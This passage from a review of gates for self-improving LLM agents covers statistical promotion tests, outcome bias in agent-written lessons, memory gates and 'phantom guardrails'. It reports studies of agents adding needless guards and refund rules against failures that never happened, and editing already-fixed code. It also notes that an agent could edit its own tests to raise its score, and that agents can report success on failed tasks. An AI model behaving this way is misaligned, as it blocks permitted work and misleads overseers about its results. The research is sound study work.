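|---|---|---|---|
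| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE promoted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. The greedy rule also promoted harmful edits, and its results with the 3B model had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE. Because PACE stopped many comparisons early, it needed to score about 18% fewer problems than the greedy rule.

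A fixed-size paired test also promoted only the real improvement and achieved the same gains. The experiment is therefore good evidence for paired testing in general, but it does not show that betting detects improvements better than a fixed-size test. The planted gain was also very large. When the researcher planted a milder instruction, whose removal added about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points with no false promotions. The greedy rule gained the full 18, but 17% of its promotions were false.

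In another experiment, no large improvement was available. The agents answered with extra randomness, as deployed agents often do, and each of the three models was run three times. The greedy rule promoted between 13 and 21 edits per run on average, and the audit classed 72% to 100% of them as false. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 1.5B agent lost 3.1 points on average, but its runs varied too much to establish a real loss, and the 3B agent lost nothing. PACE promoted two edits across all nine runs. The reported rates imply that both were false, which is compatible with a guarantee that allows occasional errors.

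Tests on a second set of arithmetic problems and on school science questions gave similar results. These experiments show clearly that the greedy rule reacts to noise, but they involved few runs, one family of small models and no tools. A support agent that looks up orders and applies several policies could behave differently.

### A later test on stronger models

Gao and colleagues ran PACE with the same stake and threshold on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, two much more capable models. The agents answered questions about documents or wrote programs, and could change their reasoning instructions, document selection, memory and workflow. Each run had 30 rounds, and each candidate was tested on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. The table covers six combinations of model and task set, with five runs of each. The Wu gate is the better of two versions that cap the risk for a whole run.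 TRUST is the gate Gao and colleagues propose.

| Gate | Average share of promotions that were false | Share of real improvements promoted | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 38–60% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 4–16% | 22.4 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 0% | 0–3% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 11–21% | 24.8 points |

PACE almost eliminated false promotions, but it missed at least five of every six real improvements. The greedy rule finished ahead of PACE in four of the six combinations, despite its errors. The starting agents had deliberate flaws; one was told to answer every question with the first title it saw. This left many large improvements to find, so missing them did more harm than it would for an agent that already worked well. The greedy rule's errors still made its score fall during a run, by an average of five points from an earlier peak, while PACE's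 falls were negligible.

TRUST promotes more real improvements than PACE because its guarantee is weaker. It is designed to keep the expected share of seriously harmful changes (those that lose at least ten points) among its promotions below 30%. This is a form of false-discovery control, which limits the proportion of errors among promotions instead of the chance of any error. TRUST also allows more room for error after each promotion and requires stronger evidence when it draws a task it has used before.

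In practice, TRUST performed far better than its guarantee, but its results depended heavily on the tolerated loss. On one combination of model and task set, it promoted nothing with a tolerance of zero, while 58% of its promotions were false with a tolerance of 15 points. A developer would need to choose the tolerance carefully, and Gao and colleagues offer no method for finding the best value.

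### Other ways to control error

*PACE* rejects fixed-size tests because a developer must choose the number of tasks in advance, and too few tasks miss modest gains while too many waste computation. But a fixed-size test is simple, and it requires fewer wins than PACE to accept a change when the developer will run the whole test set anyway. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a paired comparison that penalised regressions raised final scores by 6.2 points on average over the greedy rule, and adding a fixed-size test raised them by another 2.5 points. Their test also limits errors only for each comparison, not across the whole run, because they reuse the same validation tasks throughout.

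False-discovery control can be too cautious, but not every method that uses it is. One version tested in the PACE experiments missed the planted improvement completely at a strict setting, and with only 20 test problems it gained 41 points instead of 57. TRUST, which also controls false discoveries, promoted more real improvements than PACE in all six combinations.

There is a stronger case against controlling the risk of false promotion over a whole run. In simulations of 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues found at least one false promotion in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs when they tested each candidate at the 5% level, and in 0.15% to 0.20% when they capped the risk for the whole run. But final scores were lower under the whole-run cap in all four settings, and nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of edits with no effect. A limit on each candidate may therefore be enough where useless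 edits do little damage, but it is less suitable where one bad promotion could cause serious harm.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also uses one fixed error budget for all changes. Extra search and self-repair steps helped one strong model solve four more of 52 software-repair tasks and another solve five more. Those gains measure the effect of the added steps, so they provide little evidence of how well the gate separates real improvements from lucky ones.

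Using fresh test data is the most direct way to address the reuse of test data. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier. They reserved 49,968 images for judging changes and drew 25,000 of them at random for each test. The first change won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954, so the gate promoted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher on the images used to select it, but on the reserved images it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it.

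PACE objects that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new tasks with known answers. This is true of many benchmarks but less true of a deployed service. The shop receives new refund requests every day, and if supervisors already review a sample of decisions, those reviews can supply new test cases. The shop must still wait for enough cases to arrive, which makes PACE's ability to stop early more valuable.

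### Long runs

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Haipeng Wang, October 2026) examines what happens when a gate reuses the same test set for hundreds of rounds. It describes an agent's many skills as particles in a gas, and the gate as an outside device that lets only some changes through. Wang acknowledges that the physical comparison is loose, but the paper's results about gates do not depend on it.

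An agent may stop improving because the system has run out of useful proposals, in which case promotions become rare. It may also stop because the test set no longer provides useful information, in which case edits keep passing with apparent gains while scores on other tasks stay flat. A developer can tell these apart by periodically scoring the agent on tasks that the gate never uses.

Haipeng Wang found signs that a gate had exhausted the information in its test tasks on a simulated shopping site, where it promoted any edit that scored higher on 20 fixed tasks. Across six runs, scores rose by an average of 0.6 points on the gate's tasks but fell by an average of 4.9 points on 60 fresh ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the runs used one model and only two random seeds per setting. According to the theory, new test tasks would make the gate informative again.

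The paper also proves that if an agent is V points below the best possible score, and each round has at least a probability q of producing an edit worth at least d points, the expected time to close the gap is at most V/(qd) rounds. For a gap of 20 points, a 5% chance per round and a gain of two points per edit, that is 200 rounds. This assumes that the gate promotes every such edit. If it promoted only one in ten, which is within the range Gao and colleagues measured for PACE, the bound would rise to 2,000 rounds.

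The proof also requires that the agent not control the test. An agent that can edit its own test cases can raise its score without doing better work, and no threshold on wins and losses would detect the difference. In a 500-round run with a separate test set, the agent's score rose from 0.21 to 0.47 through only eight promotions, and the late ones added about 0.003 each, far too little for PACE to confirm with a few dozen tasks.

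## Lessons from Luck: how far one outcome should move an agent

PACE promotes an edit only after at least eight tasks on which the two versions of the agent differ. Agents that write their own notes often learn from a single run, which may have gone well or badly by luck. How much an agent should learn from one run depends on how much evidence it already has, and on whether the world may have changed since it collected that evidence.

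### The correct update

Suppose the shop's support agent can look up orders with either of two tools. The first has succeeded in 255 of 300 runs and the second in 180 of 300. If the agent calls the first tool and it fails, that tool's success rate falls from 85.0% to 84.7%. This is still far above the second tool's 60%, so the agent should call the first tool again next time.

Statisticians often describe such an estimate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. As Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, each success adds one to α, each failure adds one to β, and the estimated success rate is α/(α + β). Starting with α = β = 1 treats every success rate as equally likely before the first run. The first tool then has α = 256 and β = 46, for an estimate of 84.8%, and the failure lowers this to 84.5%. The distribution's standard deviation,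 which measures the uncertainty in the estimate, is about two percentage points, roughly seven times the change.

If m is the current estimate and N is α + β, one failure lowers the estimate by

m / (N + 1).

The same failure therefore lowers the estimate much more for a new tool. A tool with three successes in four runs has an estimated success rate of 66.7%, and one more failure lowers it to 57.1%.

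All of this assumes that a tool's true success rate stays fixed. On that assumption, the first tool would have to fail 125 times in a row to fall level with the second. Nobody should wait that long, because a string of failures suggests that the tool has broken. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the tool had broken just before the failed run and would now fail every time. After one failure, the chance that it is broken is

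0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15) ≈ 6%.

The agent should then expect the next call to succeed about 80% of the time, so the first tool is still the better choice. A second failure in a row raises the chance of a breakdown to 31% and lowers the expected success rate to about 59%, just below the other tool's. If the initial chance of a breakdown were above about 6%, a single failure would justify switching.

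Success rates can also drift gradually. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) handles this by discounting the two parameters, so old results lose influence over time. If the shop multiplied α and β by 0.98 before adding each new result, the record would never carry more weight than about 50 runs. One failure would then lower an estimate of 85% to about 83.3%, which still would not change the choice.

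### Outcome bias in people

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful case higher in 44% and the failed one higher in 9%.

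In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Experience does not seem to remove the bias. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. *The Blame Game*, Behavioral Scientist's account of the study, reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

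A bad outcome can sometimes reveal that the decision-maker knew less than the evaluator assumed, or help to estimate an unknown probability. Baron and Hershey illustrate such estimation with a deck of cards. Someone who draws from an unfamiliar deck learns something about its share of red cards, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck, replacing the card each time, learns nothing about the share because they already know it. An agent with a log of 300 runs is close to the position of the person with the ordinary deck.

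### An experiment with assigned outcomes

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a large experiment from October 2026, tested whether luck affects the lessons that language models write. It used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools. A log gave the results of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, at the same cost per call. In every world, the better tool would still lead by at least ten percentage points after one more failure of its own and one more success by the other.

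Each world had four scripted versions of a previous run. An agent chose the better tool in two versions and the worse tool in the other two. For each choice, one run succeeded and the other ended in a temporary error, such as a server being briefly unavailable. The researcher assigned these outcomes, so they were not evidence of whether the choice was sound.

A model then read one of the runs and wrote a lesson from it, using the instructions released with ReasoningBank, a 2025 memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model, the reader, chose a tool for the next run. Every reader saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. The item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the job, or a bare command to use the worse tool.

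Nakayashiki published the worlds, prompts and analysis code before making any of the calls included in the results, which ruled out choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows the share of readers that chose the worse tool, averaged over the models.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant fact |
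|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Readers might have left the better tool simply because they knew it had just failed. To allow for this, the main measure compares the effect of the failure on readers with the lesson and on readers with the irrelevant fact:

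(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. News of the failure alone had almost no effect, and the lesson also had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. When readers received a lesson about a failure after a reported success, only 0.2% chose the worse tool.

The experiment does not show why the lesson was harmful. Its advice may have persuaded the readers, or they may have given the failure more weight because they read about it twice. A memory item that recorded the failure without advice would have separated these explanations, but Nakayashiki did not include one.

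### When the log left room for doubt

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 points in those worlds and by 18.1 points in the other half.

The 4.2 points are plain errors, because if failures are independent, the beta calculation applies and the better tool remains the right choice. The 18.1 points are harder to judge, because a reader who was not told that failures are independent could suspect that the tool had broken, and a strong enough suspicion would justify switching. But the readers also knew that the log had been stable for months and that both tools were working that day, and readers given the irrelevant fact did not conclude from the same information that the tool had broken.

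The lesson added no new observation of either tool, since the model had written it from a log and a result that the reader also had. An ideal reader who knew this would have ignored the lesson. The actual readers knew only that their memory items came from earlier runs, so they could reasonably have assumed that the lesson drew on more evidence than they already had.

### Lucky successes

The worse tool's lucky successes had almost no effect. The same measure was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in eight of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

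The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes a fault and encourages a change. Other researchers have found that prompts of this kind can lead a model to fix failures that never happened. The scripts may also have contributed, because in them the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

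This result also depends on a long log. After a lucky success, the readers could still see at least 180 runs in which the other tool had done better. An agent with little experience lacks this protection. Russo and colleagues describe a program that always picks whichever of three options has the highest estimated success rate. The true rates are 90%, 80% and 70%. If the program tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises to 75%, while the estimates for the untried options stay at 50%. It may then stay with the worst option indefinitely, because it never collects the evidence that would correct it. The agent in the simulations by Shao and colleagues, whose behaviour collapsed after one well-rated refund, had no log of sound decisions to weigh against the rating.

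### Differences between models

The average was 11.6%, but rates differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, whatever instruction they had used to write the lesson. The next table gives the rates for the other eight models, along with the results for two revised instructions.

| Model | Original instructions | Added note on judging decisions | One instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant fact |
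|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so a low rate could come from careful writing, careful reading or both. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the tool could be expected to fail in about one run in eight and recommended keeping it. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson about a backup tool that had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs, against 196 of 365 for the alternative. It advised trying the alternative immediately, in the same run, if the first tool failed. That is sensible advice for recovering from an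 error, but when Qwen read the lesson, it applied the advice to the first call of the next run.

Such a lesson would look harmless to a human reviewer because it never recommends the worse tool as a first choice. Searching for the worse tool's name would not have caught the problem either. Two-thirds of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a chance failure named the worse tool, and its readers never chose it. None of Grok 4.7's lessons named the worse tool, yet its readers chose it 10.5% of the time.

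The bare command to use the worse tool served as a comparison with deliberate tampering. Kimi K3 ignored the command in all 1,024 trials and Grok 4.7 in all but four, yet both followed their own misleading lessons. A developer who tested an agent's memory only with planted commands would have passed both models.

### Two revised instructions

The first revision added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions. The writer now had to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, keeping in mind that a single outcome does not settle this, and could recommend acting differently only if the decision had been unsound. Across all 11 models, the average rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

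The second revision used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. This reduced the rate to 3.1%. The revision made both changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Neither revision worked for every model. Of the six models with the largest effects, the added note clearly helped three and the single instruction helped five. Mistral Large 4 did not clearly improve with either. A developer would therefore need to test a new instruction on the model that will use it. Testing would be cheap, since Nakayashiki has published the materials and the whole experiment cost $543 in model calls.

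Both revisions also need testing on failures that carry information. In this experiment, the right response to every failure of the better tool was to do nothing, so an instruction that discouraged all learning would have scored perfectly. That instruction might also stop an agent from noticing that a tool had really broken.

### The limits of a test with one lesson

Nakayashiki's readers had one lesson, read it once, and named a tool without running it. A deployed agent may hold hundreds of lessons and retrieve several at once. These could correct one another, or a chance failure could produce several lessons that seem to agree. An agent that switched to the worse tool would also write further lessons from its new runs.

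They also had the complete log, which many working agents would not. An agent that has only the lesson cannot check it, so it might be misled more often, though the experiment did not test this. The 11.6% is also not an estimate of how often deployed agents make this mistake, because nobody has measured how often they face such choices.

### Many reports from one source

An agent could wait for several reports before storing a lesson, but this works only if the reports are independent. If five copies of the support agent read the same outdated help page and each note that customers have sixty days to report damage, the shop has only one piece of evidence, and it is wrong.

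Several independent reports can be much stronger evidence than several copies of one report. Suppose a report is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, and the claim starts with even odds. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes the claim 99.9% likely, while five copies of one report multiply them only by four, which makes it 80% likely.

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents a gate called GovMem for this problem. GovMem first gathers similar observations into a candidate memory and records where each one came from. It then groups observations that share a prompt, a tool, a source or an earlier event, so that they do not count as separate evidence. Next it searches for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies. Finally it promotes the memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

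On synthetic data, 59.7% of promotions were false under a rule that promoted any claim that agents repeated often enough. GovMem reduced this rate to 4.0% and still promoted 96% of the valid memories. It sent 15% of candidates to review. Counting distinct sources alone did not help, as 62.5% of promotions were then false. These results show that GovMem can work when the records of origin are good, but Qi and colleagues built the test data around the signals it uses.

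They also had people label 120 candidate memories from their own project, taken from 79 recorded agent runs and some project reports. The comparison included a rule that checked only a claim's source and scope, a language model judge, and a simple rule that sent every candidate without independent support to review.

| Rule | False promotions | Valid memories promoted directly | Candidates sent to review |
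|---|---|---|---|
| Promote repeated claims | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review everything not independent | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem promoted only 31 of the 120 candidates, one of them wrongly. It avoided errors mostly by handing the decision to a person. The simple review rule was nearly as safe, promoted about twice as many valid memories and required less review, so these results give a developer little reason to prefer the more elaborate GovMem. On the 35 held-out candidates, GovMem's false-promotion rate was 11.1%, against 40.0% for the source-and-scope rule. Because GovMem promoted so few of these candidates, the uncertainty interval for its rate ran from zero to 37.5%.

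### The human check on outside candidates

Qi and colleagues then examined recorded runs of two coding agents from outside their project, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They selected 133 of 361 candidate memories for close human review. GovMem's dependency rule had promoted 72 of these, a stricter automatic check had approved another 11, and the other 50 were borderline.

Two reviewers separately labelled all 133 candidates and agreed on 59% of them. They never both considered a candidate safe to promote. After resolving their disagreements, they had rejected 114 candidates, marked 19 as needing further review, and approved none for automatic promotion.

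The reviewers rejected all 11 candidates that had passed the stricter check. The apparent verification was often standard output from a testing program, a list of files or the agent's own account of its debugging. Other candidates described failed edits, or facts useful only for the current task. Grouping copied reports cannot correct this, because even an independent observation may contain no reusable lesson.

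Qi and colleagues chose these 133 candidates because they were suspicious or important, so the result does not mean that agents never produce memories worth keeping. However, the gate's low error rate on the team's own project did not carry over to this harder material. The team also prepared a test of whether false memories damage later decisions, but had not run it.

### Independent support before a rule can act

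An agent can also keep an unproven idea without acting on it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores what an agent learns as hypotheses about its environment, each in the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will follow." The agent may run an experiment because of a new hypothesis, but it cannot use the hypothesis to guide its ordinary work until the hypothesis has enough support.

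For most tasks, the supporting observations must come from at least two separate episodes and involve at least two different objects. At least one observation must be independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced, so that a rule doesn't gain support merely because the agent keeps acting on it. The event that suggested the hypothesis is never enough on its own, and several measurements from one experiment count as a single test.

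In the household game ALFWorld, for example, an agent cooling bread formed the rule that cooling works only if it is holding the object and standing at an open fridge. Cooling a lettuce two tasks later gave the rule further support. When the agent then had to cool a mug, it walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions. A matched agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered.

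Later evidence can lead an agent to drop a rule it has adopted, which matters when the environment changes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent must find which of three keys opens a door. After 20 of the 40 episodes, the correct key changed without warning. In one series, the old rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, which led the system to discard its earlier evidence for that rule. The agent began succeeding again in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed the new rule in episode 26. An agent that averaged over all its past attempts would have taken much longer to abandon the old key.

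The team removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Each version in the table played 240 episodes, and the two groups used different sets of grid layouts.

| Layouts | Version | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|
| First set | Full system | 79.2% |
| First set | No experiments | 0.4% |
| Second set | Full system | 69.6% |
| Second set | Rules can act after one supporting observation | 68.3% |
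| Second set | Rules learned but never used in plans | 57.1% |

Removing the requirement for independent support led to only three fewer successes in 240 episodes. The agent without it did slightly better before the key changed and slightly worse afterwards. The researchers call this a null result and do not count it as evidence for the requirement. The agent's experiments mattered far more, because without them the rules it needed never gained independent support. A developer who sets such a requirement must therefore give the agent some way to meet it, such as a sandbox where it can try an action without affecting a customer.

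The gate may have made so little difference because MiniGrid is deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a second observation adds little to the first. A second observation would add more with the shop's unreliable lookup tools, but two would still be weak evidence. If the second tool succeeds 60% of the time whatever the agent does, a useless rule for making it succeed would pass its first two tests 36% of the time. Wang, Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend statistical tests instead of fixed counts for environments where results vary by chance.

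## Phantom Guardrails: checking that there was a failure to fix

The tools in Nakayashiki's experiment had failed, even if only by chance. An agent can also write a rule to prevent a failure that never happened. Suppose the shop asks its support agent to learn from a batch of failed conversations, and the agent notices that one customer received two refunds in a week. It writes a rule blocking second refunds, although the policy allowed both refunds. The shop should check whether anything had gone wrong before it tests whether the rule works.

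*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated this question with a small artificial game in which the right response was often to do nothing.

### The game and its needless guard

Each game record lists four moves on a four-by-four board, such as B2 or C4, and labels every move legal or illegal. A language model reads twelve records and chooses from a menu of guards, which are checks in the harness that run while the agent plays. One guard repairs badly written moves, one blocks moves off the board, one adds notes to the agent's view of the board, and one blocks "special-rule" violations. The model can also choose none.

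The special-rule guard blocks only illegal castling, a violation borrowed from chess. The program that generates the games cannot produce a castling move, so castling appears only where the researchers inserted it by hand. A checker written in ordinary code identifies exactly which violations occurred in each record. If a model enables the special-rule guard for games without castling, it is certainly responding to a failure that did not happen.

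Five models each made 12 runs on three sets of games. The first set contained illegal castling moves. The second contained only legal moves, but a square happened to come up more than once in three to five of the twelve games. The third contained only legal moves and no repeated squares.

| Games shown | Runs that enabled the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Real violations | 60 of 60 |
| Legal, with repeated squares | 15 of 60 |
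| Legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |

The models were selective about adding guards. On the games with no pattern, 54 of the 60 runs enabled no guards and the other six enabled only the guard that adds notes. The models also recognised a real violation without verbal clues. When the researchers removed every mention of castling and special rules, all 60 runs still chose the correct guard for the illegal move.

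When squares were repeated, the models cited specific moves as violations. GLM-5.1 pointed to a game in which B2 appeared three times and wrote that this broke a rule "that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and all three moves were labelled legal.

In 12 runs, GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 needless guards. Qwen3.7-Max produced three, DeepSeek V4 Pro one, and the other two models none. Of three models tested later, two never enabled the guard on these games and one enabled it twice in 12 runs. The 25% average therefore matches only Qwen3.7-Max's rate.

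### Three conditions for a single proposal

The original instruction told the model that it was seeing "failing games" and asked for guards to remove the failures. This description was false for the legal games, and a person given the same instruction might also have looked for a fault. The researchers varied this instruction, the information about the rules, and the pattern in the games.

| Pattern in the legal games | Instruction assumes failures | Rules stated to be complete | Runs that enabled the guard |
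|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated squares | Yes | No | 15 of 60 |
| Repeated squares | No | No | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated squares | Yes | Yes | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated squares, planted in four games | Yes | No | 13 of 60 |
| Same column, diagonal or corners | Yes | No | 0 of 180 |

The needless guard appeared only when the instruction assumed failures, the model lacked information about whether the rules were complete, and the pattern resembled a familiar rule. Many board games forbid playing on an occupied square or repeating a position. The control patterns were using one column, moving along a diagonal and playing in the corners. None of them resembles a familiar rule, and none triggered the guard.

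With the neutral instruction, GLM-5.1 was asked for whatever guards the games warranted. It still identified the repeated squares, but now described them as weak play and sometimes enabled the guard that adds notes. This change of instruction would be easy to make in a real system. The statement that a move labelled legal broke no rule, "stated or unstated", would be harder to copy. A shop could truthfully tell its agent the equivalent only if its checks covered the whole refund policy.

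Zero in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. GLM-5.1 produced 12 of the 13 needless guards in the planted version, so these comparisons mainly show what stopped the behaviour in one model.

### Why the score cannot expose the guard

Many systems that edit a harness judge an edit by whether the observed failures stop. In the game, this score is

games with no failure after the guards have run / all games.

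The score on twelve legal games is 12/12 with or without the special-rule guard. The guard blocks no legal move, so adding or removing it doesn't change how any game turns out.

Whether the guard is accepted therefore depends on how the gate treats ties. A gate that rejects only edits that lower the score will accept the guard, but one that requires a higher score will reject it if it is the only edit. PACE would reject it too, because the two versions would tie on every game.

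The special-rule guard can still pass if it is bundled with useful edits. Suppose four of the twelve games contain badly written or off-board moves, so the score starts at 8/12. A proposal that combines the special-rule guard with the two guards that fix those moves raises the score to 12/12 and passes. Given enough games, PACE would also accept this bundle, because it tests the candidate as a whole. Retesting the bundle with the guards removed one at a time would show that the special-rule guard contributed nothing.

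### Loops that only add edits

Wang, Chen and colleagues next let the models propose guards over four rounds. Accepted guards were permanent. The instruction no longer implied that there were failures, and the prompt included the current score in every round.

| Gate | Games | Runs with the needless guard after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the score falls | All legal, with repeated squares | 11 of 60 |
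| Accept only if the score rises | Some real failures | 2 of 60 |
| Accept only with a confirmed failure | Some real failures | 0 of 60 |

Under the first gate, the number of affected runs rose from one after the first round to 8, 10 and finally 11, although the score given in every prompt was perfect. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never enabled the guard in a single proposal, did so in five of its 12 runs. So a loop can produce needless guards even without an instruction that assumes failures. The paper attributes this to the model's role in the loop, which is to keep adding. That is plausible, but the loop also gave the model repeated attempts and a verdict on each one, and the experiment did not test these factors separately.

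The models added the guard in 5% of the rounds that began without it. If that rate were constant, the chance that a model would add the guard within k rounds would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 64% for twenty rounds. The real figure would depend heavily on the model, because two of the five never added the guard in this loop.

Li calls systems that only add or refine skills "expansion-only" and argues that growth alone is not learning. Even when each addition looks useful, a longer skill file gives the agent more to read every time it uses the skill. *SkillZip* (2026) measured skill files that had grown to about five times their original length after five rounds of editing.

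The effect can also extend to the agent's results. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared agents that wrote their own rules with agents that could not. In one of the five runs they tracked in detail, the rule-writing agent began 1.7 points ahead and ended 1.6 points behind, while its rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate individually. The team could not tell whether the rules conflicted with each other or took up too much of the model's context.

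Allowing deletions helps, but the model still needs accurate information about what each edit does. In a related game, models that took a second look removed a useless guard 88% of the time. When a useful repair was falsely recorded as having no effect, they deleted it 96% of the time.

For each guard, the third gate required the model to name a game containing a failure that the guard would fix. The checker then tested whether the failure was real and whether the guard fixed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to justify the special-rule guard with a game that contained a badly written move. That failure was real, but the guard would not have fixed it, so the gate rejected the guard.

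With this gate, no run could adopt the needless guard, because the games contained no castling violation to cite. The more informative result is that all 60 runs still adopted both useful guards, so requiring proof did not block real repairs.

### From the game to working agents

The game shows that a model can invent a failure and exactly how a gate can let the resulting guard through, but not how often deployed agents invent failures. The models chose from four ready-made guards, one of which hinted at unknown special rules, while a real agent usually writes its own edits and works with longer, messier records.

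Such a test can easily mislead, as happened in an attempt to repeat the finding with security defences. Models at first added defences in 59 of 60 runs on data that was supposed to be free of attacks, but the researchers then discovered that some of the text consisted of real attack instructions. In a corrected version, models added defences in 12 of 60 runs when the text contained words such as "password" and in 9 of 60 when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

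*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about practical work. It tested five models, running in ordinary coding products, on 200 real reports of bugs that had already been correctly fixed. The models still changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

The instruction affected the rate of needless edits here too. GPT-5.4 mini made them in 39.5% of cases when it received only the bug report, and in 63.5% when told to edit the code. The rate was 52.5% when it was told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, and 11.5% when it was told to reproduce the bug and make no changes if the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions, but left the code alone more often when the instruction explicitly allowed that.

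The study shows that the tendency to act when nothing needs fixing extends well beyond one model and one game. It doesn't measure invented failures in an agent's own harness, because these agents were editing a program for one task and the bugs had once been real. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes rules against violations that never occurred as a recurring problem in self-improving harnesses, but its source is *Phantom Guardrails*, so it adds no independent evidence.

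The special-rule guard was harmless in the game, but a needless guard in a working agent may block something useful. The shop's rule against second refunds, for example, would turn away customers with valid claims. In *Measure Then Revise* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), models wrote guards to run before a customer-service agent changed a database. Of 36 candidates, 32 lowered performance on the tasks where they intervened. Those guards responded to real failures, and there is even less reason to expect a benefit from a guard against an invented one.

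### What counts as a verified failure

A candidate change meant to fix a failure should come with a recorded case of that failure. Something other than the model that proposed the change must then confirm that the failure occurred. For the rule against second refunds, a program could check both payments against the policy, find that they were correct, and reject the rule.

Confirming that the cited events took place is not enough, as with the quotations that Microsoft Foundry checks against its traces. GLM-5.1's repeated moves were real events, but calling them violations was a mistake. Zep Agent Skills, described in *Learning by Doing* (2026), also matches claims about a run to recorded events. But an agent can report success for a task that failed, so Zep keeps the agent's report separate from verification by a person or a test suite.

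Shah and Kathrotia recommend requiring repeated failures before adding a rule. This requirement helps against one-off errors but would not have excluded the special-rule guard, because GLM-5.1 found its supposed violation in several games.

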